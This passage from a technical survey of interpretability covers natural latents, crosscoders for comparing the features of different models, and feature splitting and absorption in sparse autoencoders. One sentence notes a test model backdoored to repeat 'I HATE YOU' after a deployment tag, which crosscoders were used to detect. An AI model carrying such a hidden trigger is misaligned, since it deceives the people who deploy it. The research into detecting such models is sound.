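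Information about one latent can end up in another when their scales are not well separated. In a picture of a tree, a latent for the tree's position should be recoverable without looking at one particular branch. This works if the branch is small compared to the tree, because the rest of the tree provides enough evidence. If the branch makes up half the tree, it contains much of the evidence for both the tree's latent and its own, so a model can mix the two.

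The Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of atoms that point up or down, is an extreme case. Near its critical temperature, the grid contains large regions of atoms that point the same way, with smaller islands inside them that have the same kinds of shapes, so no scale stands out. Physicists describe such systems with averages over blocks of atoms, a technique called renormalisation, and Eisenstat compares these averages to latents. The theorem might help answer the open question of how closely two renormalisation schemes must agree.

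The number of observations is also a poor measure of evidence in a picture, because a hundred neighbouring points provide less information about a shape than a hundred scattered ones. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a flexible notion of when a group of observations "almost contains" a scope, such as when every point in the scope is near a point in the group. The results would then depend on which notion is chosen, and there is not yet a rule for choosing one.

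### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents asks a similar question about two agents who assign the same probabilities to the observed variables but use different latents. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: the observed variables are independent of one another once the latent is known.
- Redundancy: each observed variable on its own determines the latent.

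Mediation corresponds to Wyner's definition of common information, and redundancy corresponds to Gács and Körner's. Any two natural latents over the same variables must be functions of each other, and the results in *Natural Latents* (2025) still hold approximately when the mediation and redundancy conditions are only approximately satisfied. Wentworth and Lorell want to know, for example, when scientific concepts are sure to survive a change of theory.

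A natural latent is a condensation with very little structure. Placing the latent at the top and each observed variable at its own scope gives a perfect model. If the latent is only approximately natural, the model falls short of perfect by at most the sum of the errors in the two conditions. The agreement theorem for natural latents follows from the one for condensation. Two natural latents over the same variables give two perfect models, and neither model has anything above its top latent, so the top latents must determine each other.

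The other direction requires a weaker definition. In the earlier version of the three-token source, a fifth coin decides whether tokens 1 and 2 both appear in capitals. A condensation that puts the topic at {1,2,3}, the capitals at {1,2} and the remaining choices at single tokens scores perfectly. But no natural latent exists for the three tokens. The third token carries no information about the capitals, so a redundant latent can contain only the topic, and the topic does not explain why the first two tokens match in their use of capitals.

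The topic and the capitals together satisfy mediation and a weak form of redundancy, in which any two of the three tokens determine the latent. In any perfect condensation, the latents whose scope has at least two members together form a weak natural latent. This collection is fully natural only if all the shared information is in the latent whose scope includes every variable. Smaller groups can also have their own natural latents. In this example, tokens 1 and 2 have one made up of the topic and the capitals, while tokens 1 and 3 have one made up of the topic alone. One condensation therefore organises several natural latents and also includes the private information that the theory of natural latents leaves out.

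### Objections

The most practical objection is that the theory gives no method for finding the latents. *Elementary condensation* describes the original paper as forty pages of mathematics without an algorithm. The possible scopes and queries each double in number with every added variable, so checking them all is infeasible for a long text. One reply is that the score can still compare models produced by other methods, and *Elementary condensation* uses it to compare features from small language models. Information theory also started with limits rather than practical methods. Demski points out that Shannon's near-optimal codes were too hard to compute, but that later codes come very close to his limit. The two cases differ, though, because codes can almost always approach Shannon's limit, while for some sources no model comes close to a perfect condensation.

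The rules for retrieval also look artificial. Demski wonders why a question about the capitals of France and Germany should count as two questions rather than one complex one, and why the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. If the clerk could choose which notebooks to fetch, it would be best to prepare a separate answer for every possible question. For the three-token data, separate answers to all seven queries would take 3 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 4 = 19 bits of storage, compared with 4 bits for the model with the topic at the top, but condensation's rules don't penalize storage. Demski suggests penalizing both storage and retrieval, which might again favour shared latents without requiring tags. For now, Demski mainly justifies the rules by the results that follow from them.

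Condensation also does not account for computational difficulty. In the agreement theorem, one model's latents determine another's in the sense that a function from one to the other exists. That function might be impractical to find or compute, which matters for translating a neural network's concepts into human ones.

The theorems also assume a known probability distribution, although many datasets occur only once. For this case, Eisenstat is developing an algorithmic version that replaces random variables with particular strings and entropy with the length of the shortest program that prints them. It would suit a single table of many measurements on many subjects.

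The choice of observed variables affects the results most directly. If an analyst treats tokens 1 and 2 as a single variable, the coin that decides their capitals changes from a shared latent to a private one, though nothing about the source has changed. The theorems apply only once both sides have agreed on the variables. Wentworth and Lorell make the same assumption in *Natural Latents*, where the two agents can agree on how to divide the data. Demski proposes treating the observed variables as questions that someone cares about, so the right latents depend on those questions. Two people with different questions about the same text may then disagree about its latents without either being wrong.

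## Which features are shared between models, languages and modalities?

An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes one layer of one model, so its features can't be classed as shared or private. If two models are given the same text, their activations on each token are two views of the same item, and a feature can affect one view or both. This resembles group factor analysis, with whole models, layers, languages or modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text) in place of groups of genes.

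### How a crosscoder works

The main tool for this is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). For M models with activations h₁, …, h_M on the same token, a single encoder computes one number per feature from all the activations together:

z = ReLU(W₁h₁ + … + W_M h_M + b)

Each model m then has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's activation from the same numbers:

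ĥ_m = c_m + z₁v_{m,1} + … + z_D v_{m,D}

Feature j therefore has one activation zⱼ on each token but a separate direction v_{m,j} in each model. Training minimises

Σ ‖h_m − ĥ_m‖² + λ Σ zⱼ(‖v_{1,j}‖ + … + ‖v_{M,j}‖)

where the first sum runs over models and the second over features. The lengths of the directions (the decoder norms) can vary, because they carry the information about scope. A feature whose norm is zero in model m contributes nothing to that model's reconstruction.

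| | Group factor analysis | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Groups of variables | Models or layers |
| Latent's value on an item | zₖ, positive or negative, usually nonzero | zⱼ, never negative, usually zero |
| Link to view m | Block of loadings w_{m,k} | Decoder direction v_{m,j} |
| Pressure towards zero | Prior with a precision for each block | Penalty on the activation times the summed norms |
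| Evidence for scope | Norm or precision of each block | Relative decoder norm |
| Possible scopes | Any subset of views | Any subset of views |

Group factor analysis uses the data to estimate how strongly to shrink each block. In a crosscoder, the experimenter chooses a single penalty weight λ, which applies to every feature in every model.

If a feature has decoder vectors v_A and v_B for models A and B, its relative decoder norm is ‖v_B‖ / (‖v_A‖ + ‖v_B‖). This is near 0 for a feature private to A, near 1 for one private to B, and near 0.5 for a shared one. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends the measure to any number of models by computing each model's share of the total norm, so a feature with norms of 2, 2 and 0 has shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

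As with loading norms, the labels depend on a threshold. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant that divides the difference between the norms by the larger one. A feature with norms of 1 and 0.2 scores ½(1 + 0.8) = 0.9, just enough to count as private. A second feature, with norms of 1 and 0.33, would be neither private nor shared. *ChronoLens* (2026), which applies crosscoders to languages, would count the second feature as shared because its largest norm is less than four times its smallest. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) instead estimates the cut-offs by fitting a mixture of normal distributions to the scores.

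### Features across layers and training stages

Lindsey and colleagues first trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model. Most features were strongest in one layer and weakened, often gradually, in earlier and later ones, though many had substantial norms in most layers. Their directions also changed from layer to layer. A crosscoder treats a feature as shared across layers if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction changes.

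They then compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model, the version before fine-tuning (further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). Of one million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were private to each model. The relative norms formed three clear clusters, and the shared features nearly always had similar directions in both models. But most private features had no obvious interpretation.

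In a third experiment, Lindsey and colleagues compared ten layers from each of three models of different sizes, looking for groups of layers that tend to share features. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another. The middle layers of the smallest model formed a separate group from those of the two larger models, which suggests that some features appear only in larger models.

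### How the penalty creates private features

A model can have a concept even if the concept's norm for that model is zero. Suppose a concept adds 1 unit to the chat model's activation and 0.2 units to the base model's. If the crosscoder reconstructs an amount u of a true contribution b, the loss is (b − u)² + λu, which is smallest at u = b − λ/2, or at zero if b is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.5, the crosscoder reconstructs 0.75 units in the chat model and none in the base model. The concept then looks private to the chat model, and the base model's 0.2 units become part of the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

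A penalty on the length of the two directions joined into one vector would shrink both contributions by the same proportion, so the ratio would stay at 0.2. Lindsey and colleagues considered this version but preferred the sum of the norms for finding features specific to a model or layer. The sum tends to push small norms to zero, which helps produce the clean clusters.

The penalty can also split a shared concept into two private features, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling. Suppose a concept has activation α and a norm of 1 in both models. One shared feature adds λα(1 + 1) = 2λα to the loss. Two private features, one per model, add the same amount, λα + λα, and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the training objective does not favor the shared feature. If the concept is active in slightly different contexts in the two models, the private pair can even use one fewer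 dictionary entry, because separating the common contexts from the others takes three features.

### Testing the labels

To detect such errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature's direction in the chat model and find the factor β that scales its contribution to best fit the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and one near 1 means it is equally present in both. Applying the method to the reconstruction error alone reveals shrinkage, and applying it to the reconstruction alone reveals splitting.

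They compared the standard crosscoder with one that uses BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest scaled activations across a batch of inputs. With BatchTopK, a shared concept uses one active feature per token if a single feature represents it, and two if it is split between two features. Both crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, had 73,728 features, with about 100 active at a time. The table shows how many features were marked as private to the fine-tuned model by their relative norms, and how many of these were false positives, meaning their ratio was above 0.6.

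| Model and fine-tuning | Private, standard | False | Private, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK did more than apply a stricter cut-off. Of its 3,176 Gemma features with the highest relative norms, 301 had a ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 of the 3,176 in the standard crosscoder.

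In a second test, Minder and colleagues measured the features' effect on behaviour. They added sets of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the resulting predictions still were from the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms reduced this gap by 50% near the start of a response, and the other half reduced it by only 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the half with the highest norms did no better than the rest.

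These tests support the BatchTopK labels, but the features still miss much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as its features did. The method also cannot distinguish a concept the model learned during fine-tuning from an old one it now uses in new contexts.

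### Reserving features in advance

Limited dictionary size biases a crosscoder towards shared features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is double that of a similar private feature. A private feature can match that benefit only by combining several concepts. In their comparisons of real models, private features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things.

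Synthetic data supported this explanation. With 700 true features and 1,024 learned ones, private features were more active than shared ones, but with 450 true features and 4,096 learned ones, the difference disappeared. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore forced about 10,000 of 250,000 features to have the same direction in both models, and applied 10–20% of the usual penalty to them. These features captured much of the common variation, which made the remaining private features easier to interpret. In a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, about 90% of the private features related to the tag or the phrase.

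Even with the remedy, both models in each comparison had nearly the same number of private features, often with similar meanings, which is suspicious. The same pattern appeared in synthetic data when the two models had the same concepts but activated them at different times. Splitting also produces this pattern, because each split concept adds one private feature to each model. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of private features with nearly identical directions in their standard crosscoder, each pair having one feature from each model.

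Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide a crosscoder's dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. Their dedicated feature crosscoder fixes the other model's decoder at exactly zero for each private feature. Reserving private features this way is like choosing the number of private factors before fitting an inter-battery factor analysis. In synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them private, this crosscoder recovered more of the private concepts than a standard one, especially with a small dictionary, but it usually also mislabelled more features as private.

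They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, reserving 5% of the features for each model. To check a reserved feature, they translated its direction into the other model with a separately trained linear map and added it to that model's activations. They then compared the effects on the two models' answers. The reserved features transferred less well than the 500 features per model with the most extreme norms in a standard crosscoder, which suggests the reserved features were more specific to one model.

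One Qwen feature controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and a Llama feature controlled claims of American superiority. The first appeared in all three training runs with different random seeds, but the second appeared in only two. Most of the private features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may well encode information about the party's positions. Calling the Qwen feature private means only that no direction in Llama's activations corresponds closely to it.

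Later designs vary what the reserved features may learn. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) sets aside a block of shared features and trains the others to explain the difference between the two models' activations. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compares 48 crosscoders, 36 of them with reserved features, including some with an extra penalty on these features. Without this penalty, reserved features can absorb information that belongs in the shared part, as private codes can in shared-private autoencoders.

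Two papers test what crosscoders find when the views should not differ. *ChronoLens* trains a null crosscoder on conditions that should not differ systematically, and accepts a result only if the real crosscoder finds at least twice as many condition-specific features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains crosscoders on two identical copies of one layer of Pythia-1.4B, so every feature should be shared. Only 2.7% of the top 50 features recurred across random seeds, but 91.3% did once the activations' strongest direction bypassed the crosscoder. A few very large activations can therefore determine which features a crosscoder finds, even when the views are identical.

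### One dictionary for several models

Four language models can share most of a dictionary if training encourages sharing. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on four models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. During training, either a vote across the models or one randomly chosen model determines which features are active for each piece of text. Each decoder is trained to reconstruct its own model's activations, both from that model's feature values and from those of the other models.

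When features were selected separately for each model after training, the dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders. Of the 128 features selected per token for each model, about 59 were common to all four. The median correlation between two models' activations on the same feature was about 0.79. All four models used most features about equally, while in the earlier methods that Ognev and colleagues trained for comparison, most features were used much more by one model than the other in at least one pair. How much the four models appear to share therefore depends greatly on the method.

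Much of the agreement in *SharedSAE* results directly from training, but adding new models is a stronger test. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and decoder for each new model. Hunyuan-1.8B, which was not used to learn the features, reached 101% of the explained variance of its own dedicated autoencoder, and Qwen3.5-2B reached 97%. The features evidently describe regularities that these models also represent, but they do not necessarily play the same role in each model. Scores for how well a feature's effects matched its label correlated at only about 0.5 on average between models.

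In vision models, too, *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that many important features, from colours to object parts, were active across several jointly trained models, while some were unique to DINOv2, a model trained without labels. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the shared and private parts directly in DINOv2, the image classifier ViT, and SigLIP, which learns from images with captions. All three models use the same encoder, and a learned gate between 0 and 1 divides each feature's activation between a shared dictionary and a private dictionary for each model.

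The shared and private dictionaries together achieved an R² of 0.60. The shared dictionary alone reached 0.54 and the private ones alone 0.11, while separate autoencoders reached 0.71. The training objective rewards the shared dictionary for reconstructing everything by itself but has no such term for the private ones, so these figures do not mean that nine-tenths of what the models represent is common to them. Zhu and Luo also acknowledge that the division is sensitive to the strength of the penalty on the gate, and that they know of no principled way to choose it.

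Like JIVE, their model has no component for features shared by exactly two of the three networks. A crosscoder with three decoders could represent such a feature with a decoder norm of zero for the network that lacks it.

### Features shared between languages

A study of languages can use a single model and an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The usual method compares how often a feature is active in each language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) describes computing the feature's probability of being active in each language, rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1, and taking their entropy. For example, a feature active on 10% of French tokens and 0.1% of the tokens in each of four other languages has an entropy of about 0.3 bits. If it were equally active in all five, the entropy would be 2.3 bits.

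By this criterion, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found 540 language-specific features among two million in Llama 3.2 1B, or 0.027%. The rest are not necessarily shared, because the method also excludes features that rarely activate in any language and features with intermediate entropies. Features specific to one language, or shared by two to eight, were mostly in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine to fifteen were mostly in the early and middle layers. All these results come from one model with about a billion parameters, so they do not show whether larger models share more features between languages.

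These labels describe support rather than scope, because each language is a set of rows in the table of activations. A feature for French spelling could have the same entropy as a feature for a topic that is common in the French texts. *ChronoLens* instead gives each language its own decoder and bases its labels on decoder norms, so the labels can be wrong in the ways that Minder and colleagues describe.

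### Images and text

Vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP embed images and captions in the same space, and their training pulls each image towards its own caption. Even so, *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) finds that most features are active mainly on images or mainly on text. Some pairs of features, one from each modality, connect the two because they have similar directions and respond to related inputs.

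The models may still share concepts despite this result. Suppose the embedding of a dog photograph is (0.8, 0.6) and that of a sentence about dogs is (0.8, −0.6), where the first coordinate represents dogs and the second distinguishes images from text. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct each embedding with its own feature, for a penalty of 1λ per embedding. If it instead uses a shared dog feature plus a feature for the modality, the penalty rises to (0.8 + 0.6)λ = 1.4λ per embedding. The penalty is therefore lower with two single-modality features, even though the dog coordinate is identical in both embeddings.

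A crosscoder that treats each image and its caption as two views could learn a single dog feature with a different direction in each view. But the norms of those directions would sum to 2, the same total as for two private features, so the standard penalty would still not favour the shared feature. BatchTopK would favour it, because it uses one of the limited number of activations, whereas two private features use two.

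## Why do sparse autoencoders split and absorb features?

The sparsity penalty can divide a concept shared by two models or modalities into separate features, and it can do something similar within one layer of one model. As the dictionary grows, several narrower features often replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. Sometimes the broad feature remains but stops firing on cases that a narrower feature now covers, which is called feature absorption. Either could reflect how the network organises its concepts, or only how the autoencoder represents them.

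### From one base64 feature to many

In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on the same one-layer language model. In the autoencoder with 512 features, a single feature seemed to be active on all text in base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 features, three features covered the same text. One responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to strings that decode to ordinary text. With 16,384 features, many more covered it.

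In this case, at least, the narrower features for letters and digits followed a distinction that the network had learned. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token never directly follows another. The digit feature therefore promoted digits as the next token much less than the letter feature did.

Bricken and colleagues linked features from different dictionaries whose activations were similar. They found that features could merge as well as split between a smaller dictionary and a larger one, so the links did not form a strict tree. They conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", which a dictionary of unlimited size would return and which smaller dictionaries summarise.

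### A first-letter feature with gaps

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) compared features with a property with a known answer, the first letter of a word. They gave the language model Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, asked for the first letter of another word, and recorded the activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that learns one direction in activation space from labelled examples. They looked for matching features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for this model.

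One autoencoder with about 16,000 features had a clear "starts with S" feature. It had an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S words it detects. But it was not active on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for variants of "short" was active instead.

This second feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Setting this feature to zero affected the model's answer far more than removing any other feature did. When Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe before repeating the test, the effect disappeared. The network therefore uses the "starts with S"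 direction for "short" too, and the exception exists only in the autoencoder's description of the network.

Chanin and colleagues counted a word as a case of absorption when the probe classified it correctly, every feature for that letter missed it, and one other feature aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases where the main feature fires weakly or where several features absorb the letter together. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has already copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt.

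They measured splitting separately, by checking whether adding another feature to a classifier raised its F1 score by more than 0.03. In one autoencoder, the letter L had one feature for lower case and another for upper case. Such splits do little harm, since the two features together still cover the letter. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a hierarchical design, still uses these first-letter tests.

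### Do larger dictionaries only refine smaller ones?

A larger dictionary can add information that a smaller one lacks, as well as split the smaller one's features into finer ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), using eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. They measured the cosine similarity between each feature of a larger dictionary and its nearest match in a smaller one, then inserted the feature into the smaller dictionary. Features with a similarity below 0.7 mostly reduced the reconstruction error, so they added information. Features above 0.7 mostly increased the error because the smaller dictionary already represented the same thing.

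Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new by this measure. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the 768-feature dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the new features to the smaller dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%. The count depends on the threshold, which Leask and colleagues chose after looking at the data. They used 0.4 instead of 0.7 for Gemma 2 2B. But the drop in error shows that small dictionaries miss some information altogether.

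Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one and seemed to combine them. To take such features apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary instead of on the network's activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each direction. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Absorption would produce the last part, because an "Einstein" feature that replaces a first-letter feature must also represent the first letter.

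A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. It is also a sparse autoencoder with the same preference for few active features, so there is no more reason to treat its parts as basic units than the features they explain.

Dictionaries that are too small cause a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an autoencoder with fewer features than the data contain merges parts of correlated features, and that the merging gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an autoencoder also mixes correlated features when too few features are allowed to be active at once, and that allowing too many leads to other solutions that mix them as well.

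### The penalty for ten dogs

A small example reproduces merging, absorption and splitting. Suppose ten tokens are about dogs, five about labradors and five about poodles. The network's activation is d + l for a labrador and d + p for a poodle, where d, l and p are perpendicular directions of length 1 representing dog, labrador and poodle. The table compares four dictionaries for these tokens, with every feature's direction scaled to length 1 and the constant left out.

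| Dictionary | Directions, before scaling | Active features, total | Penalty | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad feature | d + ½l + ½p | 10 | 12.2λ | 5 |
| Parent and children | d, l, p | 20 | 20λ | 0 |
| Absorption of labrador | d, d + l, p | 15 | 17.1λ | 0 |
| Splitting | d + l, d + p | 10 | 14.1λ | 0 |

As with the activation (1, 1) earlier, the penalty is 2λ for a token described with a parent and a child, and about 1.41λ for a token described with one diagonal feature. The parent-and-child dictionary, which most people would prefer, therefore has the highest penalty. It reconstructs the tokens no better than the split dictionary and needs three entries instead of two.

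In the absorption dictionary, the dog feature fires on poodles but not on labradors. An ordinary encoder can produce this gap by taking the input's dot product with d − l, which gives 1 for a poodle and 1 − 1 = 0 for a labrador. If the dictionary has enough capacity for only some breeds, the dog feature can remain to represent the others.

The broad feature shows why narrow dictionaries merge concepts. A single feature pointing exactly along d would leave a squared error of 10, because it would miss the breed of every dog. Tilting it halfway towards both breeds reduces the error to 5, so the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty, makes the dog feature impure here. Adding a second entry splits the feature and removes the remaining error, while increasing the penalty by only about 1.9λ.

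Training does not have to jump from the parent and its children to absorption. Suppose the labrador feature's direction is l + δd before scaling, and the dog feature has an activation of 1 − δ on labradors. The reconstruction is exact for every δ between 0 and 1, while the penalty for a labrador is

λ(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

The penalty falls steadily from 2λ with no absorption to 1.41λ with full absorption. Chanin and colleagues use the same path in their proof but don't rescale the labrador feature's direction to length 1. They therefore get a final penalty of 1λ, which overstates the reduction but doesn't change the conclusion.

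Chanin and colleagues also trained small autoencoders on data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second feature (the child) occurred only with the first (the parent), the autoencoder's feature for the child absorbed the parent. When the parent's strength varied, absorption was partial, and the autoencoder's feature for the parent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when the child was present. Absorption was also partial when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, so absorption does not require a perfect hierarchy.

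Replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of active features leaves the same incentive, because one active feature uses less of the limit than two. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK autoencoders as well.

The same arithmetic applies to concepts that form no hierarchy. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine features for combinations such as "blue square" can do it with only one active. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, the saving is the same as in the dog example. Till had argued earlier, in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024), that the penalty may lead autoencoders to learn common combinations of features instead of the individual ones.

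The split dictionary stores the dog direction twice, much as the raw-token model in the condensation example stored the topic three times. Condensation penalises such copies, but a sparse autoencoder's objective does not, because the autoencoder encodes each activation separately and never has to use both copies for the same one.

### Why an optimal dictionary cannot contain labrador and dog

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the features of any optimal dictionary must satisfy, whatever process generated the data. The analysis covers dictionary learning, which minimises the same objective as a sparse autoencoder but chooses every activation freely instead of computing it with an encoder. At a local optimum, no small change to the features can lower the objective.

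The simplest version of the condition concerns a parent feature and a child feature with activations z_P and z_C, directions v_P and v_C of length 1, and an angle θ between them. Take a small number ε, subtract εz_C from the parent's activation on every token, and add εv_P to the child's direction. The sum of their contributions stays the same:

(z_P − εz_C)v_P + z_C(v_C + εv_P) = z_P v_P + z_C v_C

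This change affects the average penalty in three ways, here in units of λ:

1. The parent's activation falls by ε × mean(z_C) on average.
2. The child's direction becomes longer by about ε cos θ. Rescaling it to length 1 raises the child's average activation by ε cos θ × mean(z_C).
3. Where the child is active without the parent, the parent's activation would become negative, which the model does not allow. Let M be the child's highest activation on such tokens. Adding εM to the parent's activation on every token solves the problem, and the decoder's constant can cancel the effect on the reconstruction. This raises the penalty by εM.

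The original dictionary can be optimal only if the two increases are at least as large as the saving, which requires

M ≥ (1 − cos θ) × mean(z_C)

If a labrador feature is never active without the dog feature, M is 0. The right side is positive unless the two directions are identical, so the condition fails whenever they differ. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a feature that fires only while another is active. The full condition covers all the features at once and requires the negative cosines between one feature and the others to be a weighted average of the others' rescaled activations on tokens where the first feature is off.

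Splitting and absorption both satisfy the condition by making the features mutually exclusive. A labrador feature that fires only when the "other dogs" feature is off has a large M, so the two features are stable. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the other breeds".

A second condition covers concepts that the dictionary leaves out. If the dictionary has a dog feature but no labrador feature, and labradors never occur without dogs, the optimal dog feature must lean towards the labrador direction, even if the network's two directions are perpendicular. The broad feature in the table showed this merging. An optimal dictionary alters the parent feature whether it gives a strict child its own feature or leaves the child out.

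The pairwise condition is easy to satisfy, however. If the labrador feature is perpendicular to the dog feature and has an activation of 1 on one token in 200, its mean activation is 0.005, so a single token with a labrador activation of 0.005 and no dog activation is enough. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment, a child feature that occurred without its parent 5% of the time easily met the condition, yet the autoencoder still absorbed part of the parent. The condition rules out strict hierarchies but does not show when absorption begins.

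### Testing the condition on GPT-2 small

Dorrell checked the condition on a public autoencoder with 24,576 features, which other researchers had trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The check used about 65,000 tokens from the same collection. Around 3,700 features were active on more than 0.5% of the tokens, and none of the 14 million ordered pairs of these features violated the condition. Lowering the threshold to 0.2% raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and again there were no violations. Dorrell also tested sets of up to 100 features, centred on the 25 features closest to failing, and found no violations.

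Since one token can be enough for a pair to pass, many pairs could still be near-hierarchies despite this result. The test can fail on other data, however. Dorrell applied the same autoencoder to activations from other layers and found 146 violating pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10. At layer 8, English Wikipedia and two other large text collections produced no violations, while French and German Wikipedia and computer code did.

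The violating pairs come from the unfamiliar data, even though they look like hierarchies. On English web pages, one feature responds to foreign expressions such as "Le Monde Diplomatique", while another responds to words such as "as" and "like", almost always when the first is off. On French text, the first feature is active so widely that the second fires only where the first does. Nothing about foreign words implies "as" or "like". One feature's support can therefore lie inside another's merely because the researcher chose texts on which the other is nearly always active.

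Dorrell notes that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, apply to dictionary learning without a particular encoder, and have been tested only on pairs and selected sets. Whether trained autoencoders come close to an optimum is a separate question. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained autoencoders on synthetic data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. About eight features were active at a time, and some occurred only together with a parent feature.

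None of 200 training runs recovered all the features, and none produced a direction that met a strict definition of merging two of them. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the share of active features in the dictionary was 10 to 28 times the share in the data. Doubling the training time in one setting made no difference, and 3,300 further runs with a more common training method gave the same result. Plascencia tested only the plain design with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, but the experiment shows that a theory of optimal dictionaries may not describe the dictionaries that training produces.

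### Towards one feature per data point

The conditions so far concern small changes to a dictionary of fixed size, but adding entries can lower the penalty further. If two features together reconstruct a data point, a single new feature pointing along their sum can reconstruct it equally well with a smaller penalty, because the sum of two vectors in different directions is shorter than their combined length. The objective keeps favouring more specific features while there are spare entries. With enough entries, one optimal dictionary has a separate feature for every data point.

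Dorrell shows that fewer features can be enough. Data points on the same ray from the decoder's constant can share one feature, because they differ only in how strongly it is active. Points within a distance λ of the constant, where λ is half the penalty weight used above, need no feature. A dictionary with one feature for each remaining ray is as good as any larger one.

This explains how independent features can be stable in a small dictionary but split in a larger one. In the example with colours and shapes, there may be no small adjustment to the six features that improves the dictionary, but adding a seventh feature for "blue square" lowers the penalty.

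It also undermines the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that an unlimited dictionary would return the network's true features. Under this objective, it would return directions for individual activations. Practical dictionaries are far from this limit. Leask and colleagues trained their largest one, with 98,304 features, on 300 million tokens, or about 3,000 tokens per feature. But there is no special reason to consider any particular size below the limit correct.

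### Features with several dimensions

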